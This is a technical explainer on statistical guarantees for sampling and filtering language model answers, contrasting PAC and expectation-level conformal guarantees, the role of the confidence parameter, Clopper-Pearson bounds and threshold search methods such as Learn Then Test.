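# PAC guarantees for sampling and filtering language model answers, and what the confidence parameter costs

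## Sampling, filtering and the calibration set

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random from a probability distribution over the possible next tokens. Its answers to the same question may therefore differ. Some may be wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. A sample-then-filter procedure draws several answers to a question, discards the doubtful ones and returns the rest as a set. A statistical guarantee can then limit how often the returned set contains no correct answer.

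A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee holds with high confidence for the particular data a developer used to tune the procedure, while an expectation-level guarantee holds on average over all the data the developer might have collected.

### Why the set has to come from samples

Conformal prediction, an established statistical method, returns sets of answers with a known error rate, but in its usual form it checks every possible answer. This is infeasible for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 strings of exactly ten tokens, and an answer may be longer. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that one can sample from a language model, or search its outputs approximately, but cannot list them all. Any set of answers therefore has to start from a limited number of samples. That number, or the cap on it,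 is the sampling budget, and Quach and colleagues set the cap at 20.

Judging whether a set succeeded requires a test for good answers. This test, called an admission function, gives 1 to an answer that is good enough, or admissible, and 0 to any other. The test depends on the task. For short trivia answers, Quach and colleagues require an exact match with a reference answer, ignoring articles, capitalization and punctuation. For chest X-ray reports, they run a separate labelling model on the generated report and the radiologist's, and require all 14 labels to agree. For computer code, the test can be whether the program passes every test case.

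An admission function of this kind needs the reference answer, which isn't available for a new question, so the filter uses a score computed from the model's own output. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) adds up the negative log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, so an answer made of improbable tokens gets a high uncertainty score. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups the sampled answers by meaning and sets each answer's uncertainty score to one minus its group's share of the samples. Both methods keep an answer only if its uncertainty score is no higher than a threshold.

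The calibration set consists of n questions with known correct answers, which the developer uses only to set the procedure's thresholds. The developer can run the sampling on these questions, apply the admission function and count how often each candidate threshold would have failed.

### One question from start to finish

The prompt that Quach and colleagues give their model includes the trivia question "Which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930?" The answer is Sinclair Lewis. Suppose the budget is ten samples and the model produces "Sinclair Lewis" five times, "Harry Sinclair Lewis" once, "Upton Sinclair" three times and "Eugene O'Neill" once (these counts are invented).

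When answers are scored by group share, the two wordings of Lewis's name form one group with six of the ten samples, so their uncertainty is 0.4. Upton Sinclair gets 0.7 and O'Neill 0.9. If calibration had set the threshold at 0.75, the filter would drop O'Neill and return Lewis and Upton Sinclair. That set counts as a success because it contains an admissible answer, although the user still has to work out which name is right.

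The procedure could have failed in two ways. The model might not have produced Lewis's name in ten draws, and then no threshold could have rescued the question. Or the threshold might have been 0.3, in which case the filter would have thrown out every sample, the right ones included. In either case the result is miscoverage: the returned set contains no admissible answer. The probability of this on new questions is the miscoverage risk, and the largest risk that the user will accept is the tolerance, α. (Quach and colleagues write ε for it.)

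A looser filter lowers the risk but enlarges the returned set. If even the unfiltered samples fail too often to meet α, the procedure must abstain, which means it returns no set.

### Split conformal prediction with four labels

When the list of possible answers is short, there is a simple way to get a guarantee from a calibration set. The standard method is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) describe for classifiers in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. One example is a model that answers multiple-choice questions by assigning a probability to each of A, B, C and D, with a calibration set of 99 questions and a tolerance of 0.1.

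1. For each calibration question, compute a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means the model was badly off.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounding up if necessary. Here that is the 90th smallest. Say it equals 0.83.
3. For a new question, return every option whose score would be at most 0.83, meaning every option with a probability of at least 0.17.

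If the model gives the options of a new question 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the returned set is {A, B}.

The method works because of how the score of the new question's correct option ranks alongside the 99 calibration scores. That score is unknown, but if the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). It is therefore among the lowest 90 with probability 0.9, and whenever it is, the returned set contains the correct option.

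The guarantee holds even when the model is poor, but the sets become large. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of scores that are pure noise, where each set is a random selection of labels just big enough to reach the required coverage.

### What fails when the answer is free text

Step 3 goes through every option. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the general recipe nominally requires checking every possible response, but that in many cases the set simplifies to an interval one can compute directly. This makes the method practical for predicting a number. Strings of text have no comparable ordering, so the procedure can examine only the answers it has sampled, which may not include the right one.

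In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 25 attempts at each problem in MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, and it produced at least one correct solution for about 85% of the problems. Because a filter can only remove answers, no filter that must return something for every problem can meet a tolerance of 5% here. Shahrokhi and colleagues note that finite sampling has a minimum achievable error rate, and that below this rate the only valid "set" for some questions is the entire space of possible outputs. In practice, this means abstaining on those questions.

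Some methods assume that sampling will produce a correct answer. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) retrieves passages and then samples 30 answers for each pair of question and passage. Its proof assumes that a correct answer is among the 30 whenever the model has the most relevant passage, and its experiments used questions that met this assumption. The guarantee is sound for such questions, but a user cannot tell in advance whether a new question is one of them.

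Free text also allows many equally correct wordings of the same answer, whereas a multiple-choice answer has one fixed label. Li and colleagues give the example of calling deep learning a subset of machine learning, or machine learning a superset of deep learning. A model may assign high probability to one meaning but spread it over dozens of phrasings, so that each looks improbable on its own. The samples may also include a good paraphrase but not the exact reference string. Grouping samples by meaning deals with the split probability, and an admission function that accepts paraphrases deals with the missing string.

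With the second remedy, the measured error rate depends heavily on the test for accepting an answer. Hu and colleagues sampled answers from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and accepted an answer when its similarity to the reference passed a cut-off. The table gives the share of questions for which no sampled answer passed.

| Similarity cut-off | 5 samples | 20 samples |
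|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 7.6% |

Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the failure rate far more than quadrupling the number of samples does, so "at most 5% errors" means little unless the reader knows what counted as an error. Quach and colleagues prove that if the developer calibrates with a stricter test than the one that matters, the guarantee still holds for the one that matters. Calibrating with a more lenient test gives no such guarantee.

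### The two guarantees

The calibration set D determines the thresholds, and the resulting procedure has some miscoverage risk R(D) on new questions. For a given D, this risk is a fixed number, though nobody can observe it directly. A different calibration set would have led to different thresholds and a different R(D).

| | PAC guarantee | Expectation-level guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| In symbols | Pr[ R(D) ≤ α ] ≥ 1 − δ | E[ R(D) ] ≤ α |
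| In words | With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set leads to thresholds whose risk on new questions is at most α | The risk, averaged over calibration sets and new questions together, is at most α |
| What the probability ranges over | Outer probability: the draw of D. Inner probability, inside R(D): a new question and the answers sampled for it | The draw of D, the new question and its sampled answers, all at once |

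The confidence parameter δ is the allowed probability that the calibration set is misleading and the true risk exceeds α. Quach et al. and Wang et al. state their guarantees in the PAC form. Shahrokhi et al. and Hu et al. use the average form, which statisticians call marginal. Split conformal prediction, as in the multiple-choice example, also gives a marginal guarantee.

If a thousand developers each collect their own calibration set and choose α = 0.1, a PAC guarantee with δ = 0.05 means we should expect at most 50 of them to have a system that fails on more than 10% of new questions. Under the expectation-level guarantee, the thousand failure rates should average 10% or less, but many individual rates may exceed 10%, by a margin that depends on the size of each developer's calibration set.

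Li and colleagues call the PAC guarantee stronger than the guarantee on average risk because it concerns the individual calibration set. That fairly describes what a developer gets, but the PAC guarantee doesn't strictly imply the average one, because it doesn't limit the risk for the unlucky 5% of calibration sets. If the system failed on every question with those sets and on exactly 10% of questions with the rest, the average risk would be 14.5%, above the 10% tolerance. Real procedures rarely behave like this, since keeping the risk under the tolerance for 95% of calibration sets usually brings the average below it too.

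Both guarantees need the calibration questions to resemble the new ones. Questions are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each is drawn from the same fixed source and no draw influences another. They are exchangeable when every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally probable. Exchangeability is the weaker condition, because questions drawn without replacement from a finite pool are exchangeable but not independent. The rank argument requires only exchangeability, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note. The PAC guarantee of Quach and colleagues relies on counting independent failures, so they assume i.i.d. questions. They point out that this excludes conversations in which each prompt depends on the previous one.

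### Two sources of chance

Chance enters a sample-then-filter procedure in two places, and it is easy to credit δ with the wrong one.

Repeated answers to the same question vary. If each independent draw is admissible with probability p, the chance that k draws all fail is (1 − p)^k, and the number of draws up to the first success follows a geometric distribution. Ten draws all fail about once in a thousand times when p = 0.5, but 82% of the time when p = 0.02. If p were known, one could calculate how many answers to draw, but p is unknown for a new question and varies widely between questions.

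The random choice of calibration questions also introduces error. If half the questions in a source are easy (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.02), the true miscoverage risk with a budget of ten and no filter is about 41%. A calibration set of 100 questions might contain only 40 hard ones, which would be unlucky but not extraordinary. The expected failure rate on that set is about 33%, so a developer who relied on it would underestimate the risk. Sampling a thousand answers to each of the 100 questions would give very precise estimates of p for those questions but would not correct the shortage of hard ones.

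The δ of a PAC guarantee covers this second kind of luck. Quach and colleagues sample answers independently for each question, so each calibration question contributes one independent result, success or failure, which already reflects the randomness of its sampled answers. A calibration set of 100 questions with 20 samples each therefore supplies 100 independent observations, not 2,000.

Other work applies a confidence parameter to the answers themselves, so the notation is easy to misread. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a model's output is harmful. It uses the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact way of bounding an unknown probability from a count of successes and failures. The paper counts repeated sampled outputs, so its confidence level allows for the chance that those outputs are unrepresentative. SAFER applies the same method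 to a count of calibration questions, and its confidence level allows for an unrepresentative set of questions instead.

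## Why a promise about one calibration set needs a second parameter

A split conformal threshold depends on which calibration questions the developer drew. So does its coverage, the share of new questions whose returned set contains the correct answer (one minus the miscoverage risk). Angelopoulos and Bates note that two runs with separate calibration sets would differ in coverage even if both were tested on infinitely many new questions. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that a developer gets only one draw, after which coverage is fixed.

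### The distribution of coverage

For split conformal prediction, we can calculate exactly how coverage varies between calibration sets if the n calibration questions are i.i.d. and the scores have no ties. Let F(s) be the share of all questions in the source whose correct answer scores s or less.

1. A threshold t gives coverage F(t), because the returned set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score is at most t.
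2. The method sets the threshold at the kth smallest calibration score, S₍ₖ₎, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. Coverage is therefore F(S₍ₖ₎), which is random because the calibration questions are random.
3. Replace each calibration score Sᵢ by Uᵢ = F(Sᵢ), its position within the whole source. A question with U = 0.7 is harder for the model than 70% of questions. A randomly drawn question is equally likely to land at any position, so the Uᵢ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The replacement keeps the scores in order, so F(S₍ₖ₎) is simply the kth smallest of the Uᵢ.
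4. For the kth smallest of n uniform numbers to fall at u, one number must land there, k − 1 must fall below it and n − k above it. Counting the ways this can happen gives the density n!/((k − 1)!(n − k)!) · uᵏ⁻¹(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

The distribution of coverage does not depend on F, so it is the same for a good model and a poor one, which differ only in the size of their sets. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) gives the full derivation, and *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a compact version.

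The mean of this distribution is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, so this is a second derivation of the expectation-level guarantee. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail determines how often a developer draws a bad calibration set. The variance is about α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so quadrupling the calibration set roughly halves the standard deviation.

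The same argument works for a filter on sampled answers. Each calibration question gets the lowest uncertainty score among its admissible samples, or infinity if it has none, and an infinite threshold means abstention. These scores often tie, because a group's share of 20 samples can take only 20 values. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with ties, coverage is no more likely to fall below any given level than the Beta distribution implies.

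### Five hundred questions and a 10% tolerance

With n = 500 and α = 0.1, k is 451 and coverage follows a Beta(451, 50) distribution, which has a mean of 90.02% and a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points.

The risk exceeds 10% exactly when the 451st smallest calibration score lies below the scores of the hardest tenth of all questions in the source. This happens when 49 or fewer of the 500 calibration questions come from that tenth. The expected number is 50, so the developer misses the tolerance if the calibration set is even one hard question short. The probability of drawing 49 or fewer is about 48%.

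The same reasoning works for any other level E. The number of calibration questions that come from the hardest fraction E follows a binomial distribution, and the risk exceeds E when that number is at most n − k. The risk exceeds 0.123 with probability 5%, so one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below about 87.7%. The table repeats the calculation for other calibration set sizes, with α still at 0.1.

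| Calibration questions | Share of calibration sets with a risk above 10% | Risk that one set in twenty exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 15% |
| 500 | 48% | 12.3% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 11.6% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 10.5% |

Collecting more calibration questions makes an overshoot smaller, but the chance of exceeding the tolerance stays close to 50%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration questions enough for most purposes, which seems fair if an overshoot of a percentage point or two is harmless. It isn't enough if 10% is a hard limit.

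Vovk (2012) shows a spread of this kind on real data in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. (Inductive conformal prediction is another name for the split method.) The task was to separate spam from ordinary email with a tolerance of 5%, using 999 messages for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Eight random splits of the data gave error rates between 4.1% and 7.7%. The calibration draw explains only part of this spread, since by the Beta law it should contribute a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The test set contributes about the same amount, and the classifier's training was also random.

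A developer who tests the system on separate questions still needs a confidence level to put a limit on the true risk, because the test result is also an estimate from a random sample. Suppose the developer in the 500-question example sets aside another 500 questions as a test set. By Hulsman's formula, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points across repetitions, compared with 1.3 for the true coverage.

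### Why certainty is unavailable

A developer could choose a higher threshold than the conformal rule prescribes. This moves the Beta distribution upwards, but its density stays positive everywhere between 0 and 1. Even with the most cautious choice available, the largest of the n calibration scores, coverage falls below 1 − α if no calibration question comes from the hardest fraction α, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, this probability is 12% for 20 questions and about 10⁻²³ for 500, which is negligible in practice but not zero.

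No finite calibration set can certify with certainty, for every possible source of questions, that the risk is at most α, unless the procedure is a useless one that returns every possible answer or always abstains. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) make the same point in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*. They consider a risk below α for every data set too much to ask without very restrictive assumptions, and offer expectation-level and PAC guarantees as attainable alternatives.

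*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) explains that choosing a threshold means fitting a parameter to random data, which adds a probability of failure, δ, on top of the error rate α. If the threshold were fixed in advance, without any data, its risk would be a fixed number and δ would be unnecessary, but the developer wouldn't know what that risk was.

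### What each guarantee implies about the other

Yang and colleagues note that, in general, neither guarantee implies the other at the same α. Each implies a weaker form of the other, but the two implications differ greatly in strength.

A PAC guarantee says that the risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the risk can never exceed 1, the average risk is at most α + δ. Hulsman gives the slightly sharper limit α + δ − αδ. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is 14.5%, which is exactly the average risk of the invented system in the previous section.

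Split conformal thresholds do much better than this worst case. With 500 calibration questions, a PAC guarantee with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 requires raising the threshold from the 451st smallest score to the 462nd. The average risk is then about 7.8%, below the 10% tolerance.

A bound on the average risk gives only a weak bound on the risk for a single calibration set. If the average is at most α, then by Markov's inequality the risk exceeds α/δ for at most a share δ of calibration sets, since a larger share would push the average above α. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, this limits the risk to 50% for at least four calibration sets in five. With δ = 0.05 the limit is 200%, which is uninformative because risk cannot exceed 100%. For the same δ and 500 questions, the Beta law gives a limit of 12.3%. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) applies Markov's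 inequality to coverage on individual inputs and also finds that it becomes uninformative at high confidence.

A method could fail on every question for a share α of data sets and never fail for the rest, and its average risk would still be exactly α. Bian and Barber (2023) describe this worst case in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* and prove that two relatives of split conformal prediction, full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, can come close to it. Full conformal prediction refits the model for every candidate answer, and the jackknife+ refits it with one example left out at a time, so both use the same data for fitting and calibration.

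The proof relies on a training algorithm built for the purpose, and for α = 0.1 the inequality is nontrivial only above roughly 38,000 examples. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee for these methods but doesn't show that ordinary models behave this badly. Developers who use split conformal prediction can be mostly reassured, because the Beta law protects them against a disastrous calibration set. That law holds because the model and its scores were fixed before the calibration questions were drawn. A method with only an average guarantee doesn't automatically have this protection.

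### Vovk's bound

Vovk's paper contains a simple formula for how far the risk of split conformal prediction can exceed α. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets,

R(D) ≤ α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The proof starts from the binomial count used above. The risk can exceed some E > α only if the calibration set contains at most about αn questions from the hardest fraction E, when the expected number is En. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded quantities falls far from its expected value, the probability of such a shortfall is at most e^(−2n(E − α)²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for E gives the formula.

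At n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the slack (the amount added to α) is about 0.055, so a developer who calibrated with α = 0.1 can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 15.5%. This bound is valid but pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, 0.25, which occurs when the chance of failure is one half. At a failure rate of 10%, the variance is only 0.09.

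Vovk also states the result without this last simplification, using the exact binomial probability, as the Clopper–Pearson bound does. This reduces the slack to about 0.023, and no smaller value would be correct for scores without ties. The table also includes a bound for small α that Vovk derives from earlier work by John Langford, and a general bound from learning theory that Park and colleagues discuss as a naive starting point. The general bound holds for all possible thresholds at once and uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of rules is.

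| Bound, for n = 500, α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 | Slack | Resulting limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 0.157 | 25.7% |
| Hoeffding | 0.055 | 15.5% |
| Small-α version | 0.047 | 14.7% |
| Exact binomial | 0.023 | 12.3% |

All four rows concern the same kind of procedure and the same amount of data. Most of the extra slack that confidence seems to require in the upper rows comes from loose bounds, and a developer can avoid it by computing the binomial probability directly. The small-α bound improves on Hoeffding's more clearly at strict tolerances. At α = 0.01 its slack is 0.023, while Hoeffding's is 0.055 at every tolerance.

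These limits, apart from the VC bound, assume that the developer chose α before looking at the results. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023) point out in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* that people are tempted to choose it afterwards. An analyst who asks for 95% coverage may find that most of the returned sets contain every option, and settle for 80% instead. The original guarantee doesn't cover an α chosen this way. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla give a bound that holds for every α simultaneously, and it can be only slightly looser. In its simplest form, the slack at n = 500 and δ = 0.05 is about 0.061, compared with 0.055 for Hoeffding's bound at a single α.

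### Where the two parameters come from

Both kinds of guarantee are much older than language models. Classical statistics already distinguished regions that reach a given coverage on average from regions that reach it with a stated probability. In 1941 Samuel Wilks studied how large a sample one needs to set "tolerance limits", the ends of an interval meant to contain a given share of a population. He used two of the ordered sample values as the limits and found that the distribution of the interval's coverage does not depend on the population. Hulsman recounts how Abraham Wald extended this to several dimensions in 1943 and John Tukey to regions of general shape in 1947.

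The phrase "probably approximately correct" comes from learning theory, and Park and colleagues credit the idea to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. It describes a learning algorithm that, with high probability over its training examples, produces a rule with a low error rate. "Approximately" refers to the error rate, here α, and "probably" refers to the chance of drawing unrepresentative examples, here δ.

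Vovk brought the two lines of work together in 2012. He showed that split conformal prediction satisfies a two-parameter guarantee without any change to the method, provided one accepts the slack, and an appendix to his paper derives the result from the classical theory of tolerance regions. In 2020, Park and colleagues used learning theory to build PAC sets for neural networks that classify images, track objects in video and predict the motion of a simulated robot. Their central theorem is equivalent to Vovk's, though showing this takes some work, and they added an explicit algorithm for finding the threshold.

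The notation is not standard. Vovk writes ε for the tolerance, while Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, use α with different subscripts for the tolerance and the confidence parameter. They say the benefit of having two parameters is that it separates the randomness in the data at hand from the randomness in new cases.

### Calibrating once or calibrating often

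Whether a user needs that separation depends on how often the thresholds change. Colombo observes that in practice people calibrate a conformal model once and then use it on new cases. Suppose a company calibrates on 500 questions with α = 0.1 and then answers 10,000 new ones. If it drew an unlucky calibration set that gives a risk of 12.3%, it should expect about 1,230 failures, when it had planned for at most 1,000. As it answers more questions, the observed failure rate settles at 12.3%, because every answer depends on the same threshold. The company needs the PAC guarantee, because a guarantee that averages over calibration sets it never drew is of little use to it.

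Now suppose the company draws 500 new questions every week and resets the threshold each time. Over a year, lucky and unlucky weeks largely cancel out. The average of 52 independent weekly risks has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, so the yearly failure rate will almost certainly be close to 10%. If the company cares only about the yearly total, the expectation-level guarantee is enough, and the threshold doesn't need the extra caution required to satisfy δ. If the company instead reuses the same 500 questions, or a set that overlaps heavily with the last one, the weekly risks are correlated and cancel out much less.

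Even with frequent recalibration, δ still matters if each week has to meet the tolerance on its own, for instance because each week's answers go to a different client. A PAC guarantee with δ = 0.05 applies to one calibration set at a time. Over 52 weeks, up to 2.6 calibration sets on average may lead to errors above the tolerance, and the chance that none does could be as low as 7%. To be 95% confident about all 52 weeks together, the company would have to choose a δ of about 0.001 for each calibration.

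## How a confidence bound chooses the threshold

The Beta law describes procedures that choose a single threshold from a list of calibration scores. To adjust the sampling budget and the filter together, or to limit another kind of error, a developer can use a more general method. It starts with a setting, which is a value for every adjustable number, such as a budget of 20 samples and a filter threshold of 0.75. The developer runs the procedure with that setting on the calibration questions, counts the failures and computes the highest true risk that is plausible given the count. If that risk is at most α, the developer can certify the setting.

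### From a count to a bound

Take one setting that the developer chose before looking at the calibration data, and let R be its unknown risk. Each of the n i.i.d. questions fails with probability R, so the number of failures, X, has a binomial distribution:

Pr[X ≤ x] = Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(n, i) Rⁱ(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

This holds only if each question contributes one result. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) uses a pool averaging 4.74 answers per question, and errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.45. By the usual formula for clustered data, 1,000 such answers carry about as much information as 370 independent ones. A developer who treated them as independent would get a bound that is too low.

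Suppose the developer observes x failures. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound U(x) is the risk at which a result this good or better would have probability exactly δ:

Pr[Bin(n, U) ≤ x] = δ

Here Bin(n, U) is the number of failures among n questions that each fail with probability U. If every question failed, the bound is 1. With no failures, the equation becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, which gives a bound of 0.6% for n = 500 and δ = 0.05. For any other number of failures x, the bound is the 1 − δ quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x), which software can compute. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) gives this formula.

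A guarantee about errors needs only an upper limit, but some software returns a two-sided interval, like the one in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. A two-sided 95% interval usually leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is a 97.5% bound, which is stricter than the 95% bound the developer intended.

The proof that the bound is valid takes three steps.

1. For any x below n, the probability of seeing x or fewer failures falls as the risk rises. The bound U(x) therefore lies below the true risk R exactly when Pr[Bin(n, R) ≤ x] is less than δ.
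2. Let x* be the largest count for which that probability is less than δ. The bound is too low exactly when X ≤ x*. (If there is no such count, the bound is never too low.)
3. By the choice of x*, Pr[X ≤ x*] is less than δ. The bound is therefore too low with probability less than δ, whatever the value of R.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves the same result for any valid bound on the lower tail of the measured risk. Wang and colleagues prove it for the failure rate at one fixed sampling budget.

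### The same rule as a hypothesis test

A developer who only wants to know whether the risk is at most α can run a hypothesis test instead of computing the bound. The null hypothesis is that the risk exceeds α. The p-value is Pr[Bin(n, α) ≤ x], the probability of getting x or fewer failures if the risk were exactly α. The developer certifies the setting if the p-value is at most δ.

The test and the bound always give the same result. The tail probability falls as the risk rises, and it equals δ when the risk is U(x), so the tail probability at α is at most δ exactly when U(x) ≤ α. *I-CALM* (2026), which sets thresholds for when a language model should decline to answer, uses this equivalence to switch between the test and the bound.

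The table shows both for n = 500, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Failures | Observed rate | Clopper–Pearson bound | p-value | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.0% | 6.9% | 0.00004 | Yes |
| 38 | 7.6% | 9.8% | 0.039 | Yes |
| 39 | 7.8% | 10.1% | 0.055 | No |
| 50 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 0.54 | No |

A setting passes if it has at most 38 failures. A smaller δ would lower this limit. Basu writes that the bound holds with probability exactly 1 − δ, but failures come in whole numbers, so the chance of error is usually a little below δ. A setting with a risk just above 10% passes with probability 3.9%, which is below the δ of 5%. Allowing a 39th failure would raise that probability to 5.5%, so 38 is the highest limit that keeps the guarantee.

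### What goes wrong in a search

The proof applies to one setting chosen in advance. In practice, a developer tries many settings and keeps the one that looks best, which makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a risk just above 10%, and the developer tests each on its own 500 questions. Each passes with probability 3.9%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 55%. Real searches use the same questions for every setting, so the results tend to be correlated. This lowers the chance of a false certificate, but that chance can still be well above 5%.

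Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, where they chose among 6,480 settings to make a text classifier faster without losing too much accuracy. One baseline tested each setting separately at δ = 0.1 and picked the fastest that passed. On a question-answering task, its accuracy loss exceeded the tolerance in more than 10 of 100 random splits of the data.

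It is easy to make the mistake of searching a grid of thresholds without a valid rule for doing so. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that an earlier version of its code did this and also let the data determine where the grid ended. The published results come from a corrected version.

### One scan for a risk that moves in one direction

If the number of samples is fixed and there is only one filter threshold to choose, the search over its values needs no correction for multiple testing. Loosening the threshold can only add answers to the returned set, so it never increases the miscoverage risk.

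Bates and colleagues use this property to build "risk-controlling prediction sets." The developer starts with the loosest threshold, tightens it step by step until the confidence bound reaches or exceeds α, and then keeps the previous threshold. Suppose the developer draws 20 answers per question, scores them by group share and finds the following failure counts (invented for illustration) on 500 calibration questions.

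| Uncertainty threshold | Failures | At most 38? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (keeps everything) | 21 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 24 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 29 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 36 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 43 | No |

The scan ends at 0.75 and the developer deploys 0.80. Every test used the full δ of 0.05, although the developer tried five thresholds.

This is valid because a scan from loose to strict can end on an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it meets passes its test. That threshold is the loosest on the list whose true risk exceeds α. All looser thresholds are safe, and all stricter ones are at least as risky. Nobody knows which threshold it is, but it doesn't depend on the calibration data, so the probability that it wrongly passes is at most δ.

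Bates and colleagues assume that some setting has no risk, for example one that returns every possible label. No such setting exists for sampled answers, but the argument still holds if the developer abstains whenever the loosest threshold fails. If the unfiltered samples have a risk above α, the loosest threshold is the first unsafe one, and it passes with probability at most δ.

A threshold passes if at most 38 of the 500 calibration questions fail, meaning that at least 462 of their scores are at or below it. The strictest passing threshold is therefore the 462nd smallest score, as in split conformal prediction with a PAC guarantee.

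Basu presents a version that divides δ among all the thresholds as the standard form of risk-controlling prediction sets, but the original method does not divide δ. Basu's own experiment uses a system that reuses stored replies to repeated requests when its confidence in its interpretation of the request is high enough. The risk is the share of all requests that get a wrong stored reply. A stricter confidence threshold cannot raise this risk, so the procedure tests the thresholds in order from strictest to loosest. On a data set of 1,102 requests, at a risk tolerance of 10%, the system could answer 73.8% of requests from storage when δ was divided, and 94.0% when the thresholds were tested in order without dividing δ.

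### When the risk can move either way

The scan relies on thresholds having a natural order from safe to unsafe. Pairs of thresholds have no such order, because a developer can loosen one threshold while tightening the other. Quach and colleagues face this problem because they set three thresholds at once.

Even when a filter has only one adjustable number, a larger sampling budget can turn a success into a failure. Suppose the filter keeps answers with an uncertainty of at most 0.9, measured by group share. A correct answer that appears once in ten samples has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the filter keeps it. If the developer draws ten more samples and the answer doesn't appear again, its uncertainty rises to 0.95 and the filter drops it.

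The selection-conditioned error rate, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can also rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter. If the filter accepts 100 answers and 10 are wrong, the rate is 10%. If a stricter threshold removes 20 correct answers and no wrong ones, the rate rises to 12.5%.

*COIN* (2025) limits an error rate of this kind. It takes the largest uncertainty threshold whose Clopper–Pearson bound is at most α. It doesn't correct for the search because the rate "typically" doesn't fall as the threshold loosens, but that isn't enough for a guarantee. Even if the true rate rose at every step, the measured rate could dip by chance so that a threshold beyond the first failure passes, and the rule would then select it. The argument for a single scan requires the developer to stop at the first failure.

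### Learn Then Test

When the settings have no natural order, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the search as a multiple hypothesis testing problem. The method has four steps.

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data. For each one, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds α.
2. Compute a p-value for each setting, such as the binomial tail probability.
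3. Decide which settings to certify, using a rule that keeps the probability of certifying even one unsafe setting at or below δ. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate.
4. Deploy any certified setting, or abstain if there is none.

In the fourth step, the developer can choose any certified setting. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting is safe, so the guarantee holds however the developer chooses among them, even if the choice reuses the calibration data. For a filter, the natural choice is the certified setting with the smallest answer sets. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026), which tunes language models that generate text in blocks, takes the fastest certified setting, and choosing it after certification doesn't weaken the guarantee.

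The candidate list can come from any search on other data. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, contrast this with ordinary tuning, which picks the setting with the lowest measured risk, even though that risk may be low only by chance. They also describe a weaker target, a limit on the expected share of unsafe settings among the certified ones. This target is poorly suited to a developer who will deploy only one setting. If a rule certified 20 settings every time and one was unsafe, the share would be only 5%, but the unsafe setting might always be the one the developer would choose because it has the smallest answer sets.

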